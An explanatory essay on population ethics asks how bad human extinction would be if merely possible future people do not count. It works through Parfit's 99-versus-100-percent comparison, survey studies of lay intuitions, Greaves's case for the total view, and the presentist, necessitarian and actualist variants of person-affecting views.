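# How bad human extinction is if merely possible future people do not count

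## What extinction would take away, and who counts as losing it

Human extinction would mean the death of the last human beings. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid or a hostile artificial intelligence might cause it. Nearly everyone who has written on the subject agrees that such a catastrophe would be terrible, but they agree much less about why. The best-known answer is that humanity might last for millions of years more, and if it dies out, an enormous number of people who would have had happy lives will never exist.

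That answer comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Many philosophers in the field reject it. They hold that someone who never exists loses nothing by it, so the absence of such people cannot make extinction bad. If they are right, the usual case for treating extinction as the worst of all disasters loses its main support. What, then, would be bad about everyone dying tomorrow, apart from the lives that would never begin?

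### The parts of the loss

About 8 billion people are alive now, and a catastrophe that killed them all could harm them in two ways. They could suffer injury, illness, terror and grief, and perhaps a despair peculiar to extinction, since people in ordinary catastrophes can expect that someone will survive. They would also lose the years they would otherwise have lived. If everyone died instantly and without warning, no one would suffer, and a follower of the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who held that death does not harm the person who dies, would conclude that the victims had not been harmed.

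Most philosophers reject Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) reports that, on the most widely accepted account, a death harms someone to the extent that her life would have gone better had she not died then. On this account, a child killed at ten usually loses far more than a man killed at ninety. The natural unit for this part of the loss is the life-year, one year of one person's life.

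The account has to compare a death with some alternative, and it isn't obvious which one. Mogensen uses an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. If we compare this with a history in which the bus injured her badly and she died a few weeks later, her death seems to have deprived her of only a few bad weeks, which is absurd. McMahan instead imagines that the accident never happened. Mogensen proposes doing the same for extinction by removing the cause as completely as possible, holding the rest of history fixed, and asking how things would have gone. Otherwise every extinction would seem to take away very little, because whatever killed everyone might, with slightly different timing, have killed them a few days later.

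People also have attachments and projects that reach past their own deaths. They want their children to grow old, their language to stay in use, and someone to finish the proof they were working on. After an ordinary death other people can carry these on, but after extinction nobody can. Beyond what any living person wants, extinction would also take away humanity itself and what it has made. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* lists losses of this kind that philosophers have named: unfinished projects and unfulfilled purposes, the end of every nation, culture and family, and the end of art, science, music and philosophy.

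Only some of those losses fall on people alive today, and the rest fall on nobody. A composer whose work nobody will ever play again has arguably lost something. But if extinction means that no one writes music in the year 3000, no one will be there to miss it. Anyone who counts that absence of music as bad in itself has to hold that music, or the species that makes it, has final value, which is value for its own sake and not for what it brings about. This is disputed. Fanciullo, in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, argues against theories that count humanity itself as valuable in addition to the welfare of future people.

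Philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways and do not clearly agree on its meaning, as Finneron-Burns complains in *'Humanity'*. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, copied long before from human brains and still much like them. Whether humanity has died out in that future depends on what one wanted to preserve. For a catastrophe tomorrow, the question hardly arises, because no such successors exist yet and the end of *Homo sapiens* would be the end of humanity on any of these definitions.

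Last come the people who would have been born and now will not be.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Pain and lost years belong to *going extinct*, the process by which the last people die, while the unwritten music and the absent generations belong to *being extinct*, the later state in which there are no people. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead, and a person can dread either without the other. Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Extinction seems to differ in that no one is left alive afterward, which makes the state of being extinct hard to ignore.

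The philosopher Émile Torres sorts views on extinction by how they judge that second half. If a catastrophe killed everyone over a week, a line on a chart tracking how bad things had become would climb as people died. The views differ on where the line goes after the last death.

On an *equivalence view*, the badness of extinction is equivalent to the badness of going extinct. "Extinction" is merely the name for the catastrophe with the highest possible number of victims, and everything regrettable about it can be described in terms of suffering and early death. So on this view, if humanity could go extinct without either, there would be nothing to regret.

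On *further-loss views*, the line jumps when nobody is left, because extinction involves a loss beyond what happens to the people who die. The size of the jump depends on the theory. Derek Parfit thought it was so large that the step from 99 percent dead to everyone dead was much bigger than the step from peace to 99 percent dead.

A *pro-extinctionist* thinks a world without people would be better than one in which they carry on, and so does not count extinction as an overall loss. Most defenders of this view agree that killing everyone would be monstrous. David Benatar, the best known of them today, accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children. A pro-extinctionist also need not think an empty world would be good, since it may merely be the least bad one available.

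Torres's scheme helps classify views, but it doesn't give reasons to hold any of them. Those reasons depend largely on whether people who might never exist should count at all.

### Whose welfare counts

*Present people* are the roughly 8 billion alive now. *Necessary people* exist whichever of the compared options happens, while *contingent people*, or merely possible people, exist under one option but not another. If we compare extinction tomorrow with survival, the necessary people are the present people, since anyone born later exists only if humanity survives. If extinction would instead come in fifty years, the children born before then are also necessary people.

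The table shows how the main theories treat a contingent person. The first three rows are Mogensen's, and the fourth adds a life of misery. The numbers measure how well each person's whole life goes, and a life below zero is not worth living.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| D | 5 | −5 | 0 |

On the **total view**, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, whoever has it. C is best, followed by B, A and then D. B is better than A, although Afryea gains nothing, because it adds Beom-seok's good life. The survey article *Population Ethics* gives the motive that happy people are a good thing, and more of a good thing makes an outcome better, other things being equal. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, reaches much the same conclusion by starting from miserable people, whom nearly everyone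 agrees it is bad to add. He finds no good defence of treating happy people differently, and infers that there is about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

On **person-affecting views**, what matters morally is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argued that even a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on happiness, should think this way. He reasoned that the only relevant question about an act is how it would affect others, and that it cannot affect people who never exist. He later summarized his view as "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

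In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit described the disagreement as being about the form of a moral principle. "We ought to increase happiness" is impersonal because it treats happiness as a quantity, which can be increased by adding people. "It is better to do what affects people for the better" applies only if there is someone to benefit. Ordinary feelings about death and birth give some support to the second principle. Greaves (2016), whose lecture slides *Extinction risk and population ethics* end up on the other side, states the thought fairly: a death in childhood is tragic because a particular person loses most of a life, whereas a non-birth takes nothing from any actual person.

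Taken strictly, though, the thought also implies that adding a miserable life makes the world no worse, which hardly anyone can believe. *Population Ethics* states the strict version as two premises: an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and nobody's welfare can be compared between existing and not existing. Together they imply that Beom-seok's existence can make the world neither better nor worse, so D, in which his life is miserable, is no worse than A.

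**The Asymmetry**, which McMahan named in 1981, keeps the half that people find attractive. On this view, there is reason against creating a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one for its own sake, so D is worse than A, but B and C are not better than A. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014), a doctoral dissertation, defends the Asymmetry. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) explains the usual motive for it through the idea of a complaint. If we create someone whose life is bad, that person is a victim who can complain of what we did, whereas declining to create someone whose life would have been good leaves no victim to complain.

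Philosophers state the Asymmetry in two ways. Thomas and Frick state it as a claim about what we have reason to do, or ought to do, while Mogensen states it as a claim about which outcomes are better. Someone could accept the first version and still think that a world with more happy people is better. Only the second version excludes merely possible future people when we assess how bad extinction would be.

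That second version includes *neutrality*, the claim that adding a person with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Defenders of neutrality usually say that A and B are *incommensurate*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. They say this because A and B cannot be equally good in the table. If A were exactly as good as both B and C, then B and C would be equally good. But B and C contain the same two people, and C is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody. The philosopher John Broome showed that if outcomes are incommensurate in this way, neutral additions become "greedy", able to cancel something good or bad that comes along with them.

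### The benchmark

On the total view, most of the loss from extinction comes from the people who never get to exist, so its size depends mainly on how many there would have been. Thomas suggests that one can easily tell a story in which, if things go smoothly, there will be 10^16 future people, or ten thousand trillion. At 80 years each, that makes 8 × 10^17 life-years, all of which count as a loss if the lives would have been good. Even a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 extra lives amounts to ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive, and Thomas remarks that such a chance might easily be worth all the welfare of everyone currently living.

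The benchmark of 8 × 10^17 life-years is an illustration, not a forecast. It is physically plausible, since a population of today's size would reach it in 100 million years, and Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the Earth could remain habitable for about a billion. But humanity may not survive that long. Thorstad uses a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of ending humanity. If the risk is 20 percent a century, a level some researchers take seriously for this one, the expected future is worth only four centuries. At today's population that is about 3.2 × 10^12 life-years, 250,000 times smaller than the benchmark. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is still about a thousand times smaller. It is also uncertain whether the lives would be good. Near the end of his career, Parfit said only that our descendants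 might make the future very good.

The benchmark explains why person-affecting conclusions about extinction can sound callous. Greaves calls the position that leaves out unlived lives the "dismissive view" and describes the remaining badness as relatively moderate, but it is moderate only compared with numbers like Thomas's. Greaves's outline of the position also mentions pain and suffering but not the years of life that the dead lose, which total hundreds of billions for the people alive today.

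Equivalence theorists who reject Epicurus can count those lost years of life in full, along with the suffering. They can also count broken projects and attachments, so far as this harms the people who hold them. They do not count the end of humanity as such or the people who are never born. Further-loss theorists count all the same harms but disagree about what else to add. Those who hold the total view add the people who are never born, and value art and science for the welfare they bring to someone. Others add the final value of humanity or its culture and may give the happiness of the unborn no weight, so a philosopher can agree with Narveson about making happy people and still hold a further-loss view. Most pro-extinctionists count the harm to the dying much as equivalence theorists do, but they count the absence of future people as a gain because those people would have suffered or,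 for some pro-extinctionists, because they would have damaged the rest of nature.

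## Parfit's comparison of 99 percent and 100 percent mortality

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The 99 percent war would be worse than peace, and the war that kills everyone would be worse still. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between the 99 percent war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater".

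His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization lasted a billion years and we shrank that history to a single day, the roughly 6,000 years so far would take about half a second. A war that killed everyone would end that history, while one that killed 99 percent of today's 8 billion people would leave 80 million, roughly the population of Germany, whose descendants could still live through the rest of the day.

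Parfit named two groups who would accept his verdict for different reasons. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, and extinction would remove nearly all the happiness there could have been. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares instead about the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They care most about the highest achievements of these kinds, and Parfit thought those would come in future centuries. He had particular hopes for his own subject, ethics, because he believed that many people had studied it systematically without religion only since about 1960.

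People who give no weight to the happiness of the unborn can still accept the second ground, because it doesn't depend on how happy future scientists and composers would be. It relies on a guess that the best work is still to come, which is more plausible for physics than for epic poetry. A strict person-affecting view rules out both grounds, because after extinction there would be no one left to be worse off for the missing discoveries.

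Parfit did not offer the comparison as an argument against person-affecting views, which he thought he had already dealt with earlier in the book using what he called the non-identity problem. An energy policy might cause a catastrophe centuries later, but also change who meets whom and when they have children, so that the eventual victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were still worth living, the policy would be worse for none of them, yet it seems plainly objectionable. Parfit concluded that the right principle of beneficence could not be about what is good or bad for the people affected, but he admitted that he had not found that principle. It would have to avoid the *Repugnant Conclusion*, on which a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives. The total view implies that conclusion, so Parfit could not just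 assume it when he turned to extinction. This may be why he was careful to say that two very different groups would agree with him.

### Counting the two steps

With 8 billion people alive, going from no deaths to 99 percent mortality kills 7.92 billion, and going from 99 to 100 percent kills 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the first step is 99 times as large a loss as the second. The table adds future people under two assumptions about their number, and in both cases the survivors of a 99 percent catastrophe recover fully.

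| Who counts | Loss from peace to 99 percent | Loss from 99 percent to everyone | Greater step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 7.92 billion | 80 million | The first, by 99 to 1 |
| They and 40 billion future people | 7.92 billion | About 40 billion | The second, by about 5 to 1 |
| They and 10^16 future people | 7.92 billion | About 10^16 | The second, by about 1.3 million to 1 |

The last row uses the benchmark, and the middle row uses the four centuries that humanity could expect at a risk of 20 percent a century. Under a gloomy forecast, the step from 99 to 100 percent mortality is still greater than the step from peace to 99 percent, but only modestly, rather than "very much greater" as Parfit held. The two steps would be equal with 7.84 billion future people, which is fewer than are alive today.

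Counting people is crude because it treats the remaining years lost by someone who dies as equal to a whole life that is never lived. If the dead would have lived another 40 years on average, counting life-years instead roughly doubles the ratio in the last row.

Parfit's conclusion depends much more on the assumption that humanity would recover. In his critique of the usual case for preventing extinction, Thorstad accepts that the survivors of a 99 percent war would probably rebuild. But they might dwindle and die out, or remain a small population for good. If the 99 percent catastrophe alone would reduce humanity's expected future by more than half, the difference between peace and 99 percent mortality is greater than the difference between 99 and 100 percent, even on the total view. This is a real possibility, because two of the three population models examined in Alexandrie and Eden's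 *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023) do not predict that the population recovers.

Suppose, though, that a defender of the total view and a defender of a simple person-affecting view agree about all of this. They expect the same number of deaths, the same recovery and the same long future. They also put the three outcomes in the same order, with peace best and extinction worst. Their disagreement is only about which step is greater, and it comes from whether the people who would descend from the survivors count. (Someone who accepts the Asymmetry might dispute even the order, if many of those descendants would have miserable lives.)

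The person-affecting view implies that killing everyone is about 1 percent worse than killing 99 percent of everyone, because the last 80 million deaths count exactly as much as any other 80 million. Killing 99 percent would already be far worse than anything that has ever happened, so the view does not imply that extinction would be a minor matter.

### Whether the intuition is evidence

Many readers share Parfit's judgment, and it seems to support an argument against person-affecting views. The argument is that if only present people count, the first step, from peace to 99 percent mortality, is 99 times as bad as the second, from 99 to 100 percent. But the second step is obviously worse, so more than present people must count.

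One can accept that the second step is greater without accepting that possible people's happiness makes it greater. Parfit's own second ground is one alternative explanation. Mogensen describes another, that humanity is an existing thing of value that we ought to conserve. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, develops this view as a response to humanity's final value. The argument therefore threatens equivalence views but not neutrality about creating happy people.

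Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him. If he was right, defenders of person-affecting views could say that common sense supports their position. The psychologist Stefan Schubert writes in *The psychology of existential risk* (Practical Ethics, 2019) that people had often cited this prediction but nobody had tested it.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on members of the British and American public and on Oxford students. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll of the partial catastrophe from 99 percent to 80 percent, to make recovery more believable. At today's population, the partial catastrophe would then kill 6.4 billion people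 and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more, so the first loss is 4 times the second, rather than 99 times as in Parfit's version.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second outcome and extinction. The researchers counted a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if she chose the difference between the second outcome and extinction.

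Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. The control version listed only the three outcomes. The second replaced people with zebras, chosen because losing them would have little effect on humans. In the third, the catastrophe killed nobody but made 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children. In the fourth, participants read the control outcomes and were asked to remember the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe but not from extinction. In the fifth, which the researchers called utopia, participants read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future better than today in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression.

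The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column comes from a separate study of people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through a newsletter and social media groups.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
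|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit predicted, most members of the public thought the first step was the greater, including about four in five in the control version. The British study was the largest, with 1,251 participants across the five versions, and the American one had 855. The majority was smaller among the 196 students, and only two-thirds of those in the control group had ranked the outcomes as expected. The figures for people devoted to reducing existential risk come from 28 answers in one version and 37 in the other. Many of those people had probably met Parfit's argument before, so their answers are weak evidence of how someone new to the comparison would judge it.

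In a preliminary American study of 183 people, 78 percent nonetheless called human extinction bad, and participants on average thought reducing the risk deserved somewhat more funding than other areas of government.

Schubert and colleagues think people answer as they do in the control version because they feel strongly for the victims and overlook what comes later. They tested the first half of that explanation with the sterilization version, in which nobody dies, so sympathy for the dead can't make the first step seem worse. The British share rose from 23 to 47 percent. The American share rose only from 19 to 29 percent, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

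Even when nobody was killed, most participants in both countries still judged the first step to be greater. This is some evidence against the idea that people would side with Parfit if the deaths didn't distract them. But sterilization is a poor way to remove harm from the comparison, because unwanted infertility seriously harms the people who suffer it. Four times as many people suffer it in the first step as in the second, so a person who cares only about that harm should still choose the first step.

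The utopia version had the largest effect everywhere. Someone who cared only about what the catastrophe does to its victims would have no reason to answer the utopia and control versions differently, since the same share of people die in both. The rise from 23 to 77 percent among the British therefore suggests that many people also care about something beyond the victims, at least when prompted to consider it.

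The result doesn't show what that something is. The utopia text describes a future with happier people. It also states that humanity returns to its original size after the partial catastrophe, which the control text leaves open, and that in the extinction outcome "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which is close to Parfit's second ground. Participants who chose the second step might have been thinking of the happiness of people not yet born or of lost knowledge, or they may simply have been reassured that the survivors would recover. The researchers infer that the quality of the future matters to people, because the utopia text changed answers more than the reminder did. But the reminder doesn't mention culture, so the utopia text's mention of it could explain part of the difference.

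The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public evaluations of research, asked while deciding whether to evaluate the paper if a text that dwells on how wonderful survival would be amounts to "leading the witness". It also questioned how much quick choices by online participants could show, and whether such participants represent the British or American public. These comments came from a quick skim and were partly devil's advocacy, but the complaint about leading participants seems fair, because the utopia text gives them a vivid reason to choose the second step and none to choose the first.

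The researchers have one more piece of evidence that reflection leads people towards Parfit's view. In both the British and American samples, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an answer that springs to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers call this result suggestive. It is not conclusive, because people who do well on the test may differ from others in many ways, and doing well does not guarantee that they are right about whose welfare counts.

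### Later surveys

The American and student studies repeated the British one, but no independent team appears to have rerun Parfit's comparison since. The closest later studies are by overlapping groups of researchers and are on related questions.

One of these is whether ordinary people accept neutrality. In the preliminary American study from 2019, participants rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint, and people who gave higher ratings were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22). *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found more clearly that participants saw creating happy people as good and creating unhappy people as bad. If most people think this way, common sense does not support neutrality, regardless of how people judge the 80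 percent catastrophe.

The economist and philosopher Stijn Bruers assessed this claim for The Unjournal and had only weak confidence in it. He expects such judgments to depend on which other populations are available, and thinks people might lean towards the Asymmetry when it would help them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The same experiments also give a reason to be wary of relying on lay opinion. Participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world as long as this raised average welfare. The total view and the Asymmetry both condemn that choice, so anyone who cites these participants in support of either view has to explain why we should trust their judgment in one case but not the other.

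In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people about extinction within about a century. In each sample, 66 to 70 percent said it would be bad, 21 to 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. On average, participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but tended to consider even a painless one bad.

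These researchers also asked Americans to rate possible reasons for thinking extinction good or bad. The most popular reasons for thinking it bad were that it would destroy all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. The loss of progress is close to Parfit's second ground, and every person-affecting view can count the suffering as a harm. The duty to future generations could mean a duty to make sure that there are future generations, which person-affecting views deny, or a duty to look after whoever comes along, which most of these views accept.

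### Judgments that move with the wording

Defenders of person-affecting views can cite the control version of these surveys, where a large majority agrees with the simple count of deaths, while defenders of the total view can cite the utopia version, where an almost equally large majority disagrees with it. Because changing a few sentences can reverse the majority, the answers seem to be weak evidence for either view.

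People should change their answers when they learn something relevant. On the total view, the difference between 99 and 100 percent mortality is greater when the future is longer and happier, so someone who moves towards Parfit's view after reading about utopia may just be taking in the facts. But the long-term reminder gave participants almost no new information, since anyone who thinks about it can see that extinction rules out a future and a partial catastrophe may not. Yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Either the participants in the control group had not thought about the future, or the reminder hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. In both cases, the control result does not look like a considered rejection of future people.

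Other answers about extinction change just as easily. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent, but it fell to 9.5 percent when participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Considering the city first hardly changed how they wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, so the lower figure did not reflect a general change in their attitudes to extinction.

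A more basic problem is that neither answer to Parfit's question shows which view in population ethics a person holds. Someone who accepts the total view but doubts that humanity would recover from losing 80 percent of its members can reasonably say the first step is worse. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people but loves science can say the second is worse. A survey of what people think about merely possible lives would have to hold recovery and culture fixed and vary only the happiness of the people who come later.

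### Greaves's case for the serious view

The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends a conclusion like Parfit's without relying on anyone's reaction to his three outcomes. On what she calls the "serious view", the happy lives that extinction prevents are an astronomical loss. She gives the example of a loss 100,000 times as great as the value of making every life 10 percent better for a century, which assumes that humanity could otherwise have lasted a million years at its present size and quality of life. Given such stakes, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can be one of the most important things we can do.

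Greaves argues by elimination. She assumes that when two outcomes contain the same people, the one with more total welfare is better, other goods being equal. Then she asks how to extend this to outcomes with different people. One candidate is *averagism*, on which higher average welfare is better. Greaves rejects it because it sometimes favours adding a few miserable people over adding many people whose lives are worth living but below the average. Averagism also makes the value of having a child today depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since the average includes everyone who ever lives.

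She considers three ways of making a person-affecting view precise. On the first, adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. This fails because of cases like Beom-seok's, whose good life could have been better still. On the second, outcomes with different numbers of people are never comparable, but a world of a million extremely happy people is clearly better than one with a million and one people in extreme misery. On the third, only present people count, which absurdly implies that a future of bliss for later generations is no better than a future of hell.

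That leaves the total view, which Greaves concedes implies the Repugnant Conclusion. She thinks this conclusion is remarkably hard to avoid without accepting something worse. If she is right, the survey results hardly matter, because people who choose the first step have either overlooked future lives or relied on a principle that cannot be made coherent.

But an argument by elimination works only if it rules out every alternative. The objection about the million and one miserable people defeats the view that different-sized populations are *never* comparable. It does not apply to the Asymmetry, which counts those miserable lives as bad, although Broome's charge of greediness may apply.

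The objection about bliss and hell is aimed at people who count only those alive now. A more moderate person-affecting view also counts everyone who will exist anyway. If the same people would be born into either future, defenders of this view can say that bliss is better for them. They can't give this answer if different people would be born, which is the same difficulty that Parfit's energy policy example raises.

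## Counting only people who exist or will exist anyway

On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is exactly as bad as its effects on the people it happens to. About 8 billion people are alive, and if they have about 40 years left on average, a catastrophe that killed them all tomorrow would take away 320 billion life-years. The true average may be slightly higher. According to Science News' *Getting Old, Faster and Faster*, Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov (2008) found in *The coming acceleration of global population ageing* that people had a mean age of 30 and 44 years left to live. That would make the loss 352 billion life-years, but 40 years is close enough for a round figure.

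In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donation that saves a child from dying of malaria and gives the child another 70 good years. Extinction tomorrow would take as many years of life from existing people as the deaths of about 4.6 billion such children, not counting pain or grief. The benchmark of 8 × 10^17 life-years is 2.5 million times larger, but a defender of the strict view will reply that nobody loses those years.

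This reply need not treat merely possible people as if they don't matter. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) accepts that they matter for their own sakes, and even that a happy person is better off existing than never existing. But she thinks a person can matter without all of her losses mattering. Her *loss distinction thesis* holds that a loss someone sustains in a possible future counts against that future only if she exists in it. A child hit by a car exists in the future where she is hurt, so her loss counts. A happy child who is never conceived also loses something, but her loss doesn't count because she doesn't exist in the future where she sustains it. In practice, Roberts says, we don't have to have children, but if we do, we should make things better for them rather than worse.

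The thesis leads to the Asymmetry. McMahan objects that the miserable child and the happy child both have much at stake, so anyone who counts the first child's misery should also count the happiness the second would miss. Roberts agrees about the stakes but replies that the miserable child exists in the future that is bad for her, while the happy child does not exist in the future where she misses out on happiness. She concludes that, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, provided no other available future is better still for the additional people. A critic could complain that the thesis just restates the Asymmetry in terms of losses. Roberts claims only that the thesis is credible, and that McMahan can't assume it is false when that is the point in dispute.

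The strict view also spares living people some extreme demands. Thornley, who rejects person-affecting views, points out that the total view could require us to make our wonderful lives barely worth living for a slightly better chance of a long and happy future. Roberts has a related worry about McMahan's claim that extinction is the worst thing that could realistically happen. If it is, we should apparently avoid it even when survival would make life much worse for many people who exist anyway.

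### Present, necessary and actual people

Who counts is obvious if extinction happens tomorrow, but person-affecting views differ on who counts if it happens later. On **presentism**, only people who exist now count. On **necessitarianism**, only people who will exist whichever available option is chosen count. On **actualism**, everyone who ever exists in the actual world counts, including those not yet born.

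To compare these, suppose a hidden device will kill everyone instantly on a set date, and we can disarm it now or leave it alone. Suppose also that everyone would otherwise live to 80, and that there are equally many people of every age. Then 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, 100 million are born each year, and the victims lose 320 billion life-years whenever the device goes off. Treating this loss as constant is roughly realistic, since Lutz and colleagues expected people at the end of this century to have 41 years left on average. The table shows how many of the lost life-years belong to people who count.

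| Extinction comes | Presentism | Necessitarianism, if the same people are born before that date either way | Necessitarianism, if our choice changes every later birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 320 billion | 320 billion | 320 billion |
| In 30 years | 125 billion | 320 billion | 125 billion |
| In 150 years | 0 | 320 billion | 0 |

In 30 years, 5 billion of today's people will still be alive, with 25 years left on average, or 125 billion life-years in total. The 3 billion people born in the meantime will have another 195 billion life-years left, which a presentist ignores.

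In 150 years everyone now alive will be dead, so the device can't shorten the life of anyone who counts for a presentist. The only remaining harm is the effect of the prospect on us today. Da Silva (2015) mentions two such effects in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*. James Lenman suggests that we take some joy in knowing there will be future generations, and Samuel Scheffler argues that knowing extinction was imminent would undermine our ability to value things now. But 150 years away is not imminent, and the device would cause no distress if nobody knew about it. It might still frustrate our wishes for our great-grandchildren, but that seems a very small part of what is wrong with a device that kills 8 billion people.

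The presentist verdict also changes over time. A presentist today sees almost no reason to disarm the device, while a presentist living just before the explosion sees 320 billion life-years at stake. The only change in the device or its victims is that the victims have been born. Few philosophers defend presentism in this pure form.

Necessitarianism looks much better, because people who will be born anyway count before their birth. But a decision can change who is born later, as in Parfit's energy policy example. Carl Shulman argues in a blog post, *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), that almost any action on Earth does this through chaotic "butterfly effects". The engineer who disarms the device gets home late that evening, and she and her husband conceive a different child, or none. That child grows up and changes other people's days. After 150 years, the two possible futures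 may have nobody in common. This is the case in the last column of the table, where necessitarianism agrees with presentism.

For the device with 30 years to run, the loss depends on how quickly disarming it would change who is born. If someone disarms it by flipping a switch in an empty vault, most births might stay the same for a few years, and the loss would be between 125 and 320 billion life-years. If disarming it takes an international treaty and a year of news coverage, the loss will be near the bottom of that range. It is strange that the deaths of 3 billion young people should count for less because the effort to save them drew more attention.

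The loss can also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the same people would be born whether or not we disarm the device, so all of its victims are necessary people. Now add a third option, a new child allowance that would change who is born from next year. Most of the victims would not exist under that option, so they are no longer necessary people, and their deaths no longer count when we compare disarming the device with leaving it alone.

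Some person-affecting views, which Thornley calls "wide", fix this problem by loosening the link to particular people. They pair people in one future with different people in the other and treat each pair almost as if it were one person. Someone the device kills at 40 might be paired with someone who would have lived to 80 if we had disarmed it, and the 40-year difference counts. A wide necessitarian can therefore find a loss of 320 billion life-years on all three dates while giving no weight to the 10^16 people who have no partner in the future where humanity goes extinct. On a wide view, though, a future can be worse even if no particular person is worse off in it. That is a drawback, because much of the appeal of person-affecting views came from the thought that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone.

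Roberts's approach could also avoid this problem. To judge whether one future is worse than another, her test compares how a person fares in the first with how that person fares in any other available future, even if they never exist in the second. So the device's victims might count if someone could also disarm it on its last day, after all of them had been born. The test gives only a necessary condition for one future to be worse than another, so it allows the right verdict about the device but doesn't guarantee it.

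A different problem for actualism is that our choice helps determine who is actual. Suppose first that our choice doesn't affect births before the explosion. If the device goes off, the actual people are its victims and everyone who lived before them, and the loss is 320 billion life-years on any of the three dates. If we disarm it, the 10^16 people who come later are actual too. On the simplest version of the view, which adds up the welfare of actual people in each outcome, the extinction we prevented would have meant losing about 8 × 10^17 life-years, so extinction counts as 2.5 million times worse if we prevent it than if it happens.

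In the cases so far, the actualist prefers disarming the device whether or not we actually disarm it. That can change when our choice affects who is born. If we leave a 150-year device alone, the actual people include billions who would never have been born had we disarmed it. Most of them live full lives, and even those it kills may have had good ones, so adding up the welfare of actual people favours leaving the device alone. If we disarm it, a different set of people is actual, and the same method favours disarming it. Actualism then implies that we acted rightly whichever we did, even if disarming the device would have required no sacrifice.

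If later generations would be miserable, actualism can instead make either choice wrong. Suppose we could prevent their existence by making a small sacrifice. If we don't, they are actual and we should have made the sacrifice. If we do, they are never actual, and our sacrifice benefits nobody. Thornley notes that a requirement that holds only if we comply with it lacks the usual force for someone still deciding what to do. An actualist can avoid some of these problems by pairing people up, as wide necessitarians do, but this has the same drawback as it does for them.

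### Could there be vastly more necessary people?

The necessary people in the table never outnumber the world's population at the time of the catastrophe. Shulman argues that this could be a huge underestimate, because there might be astronomical numbers of necessary people. If we give that possibility any serious credence, he thinks, it accounts for most of the expected effects of our actions on necessary people. He is replying to philosophers such as Michael Plant, who uses a person-affecting view to argue for focusing on short-run benefits to long-lived creatures that already exist.

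One of Shulman's three possibilities is that people alive now will live enormously longer than another 40 years. The other two are stranger and change which people count as necessary.

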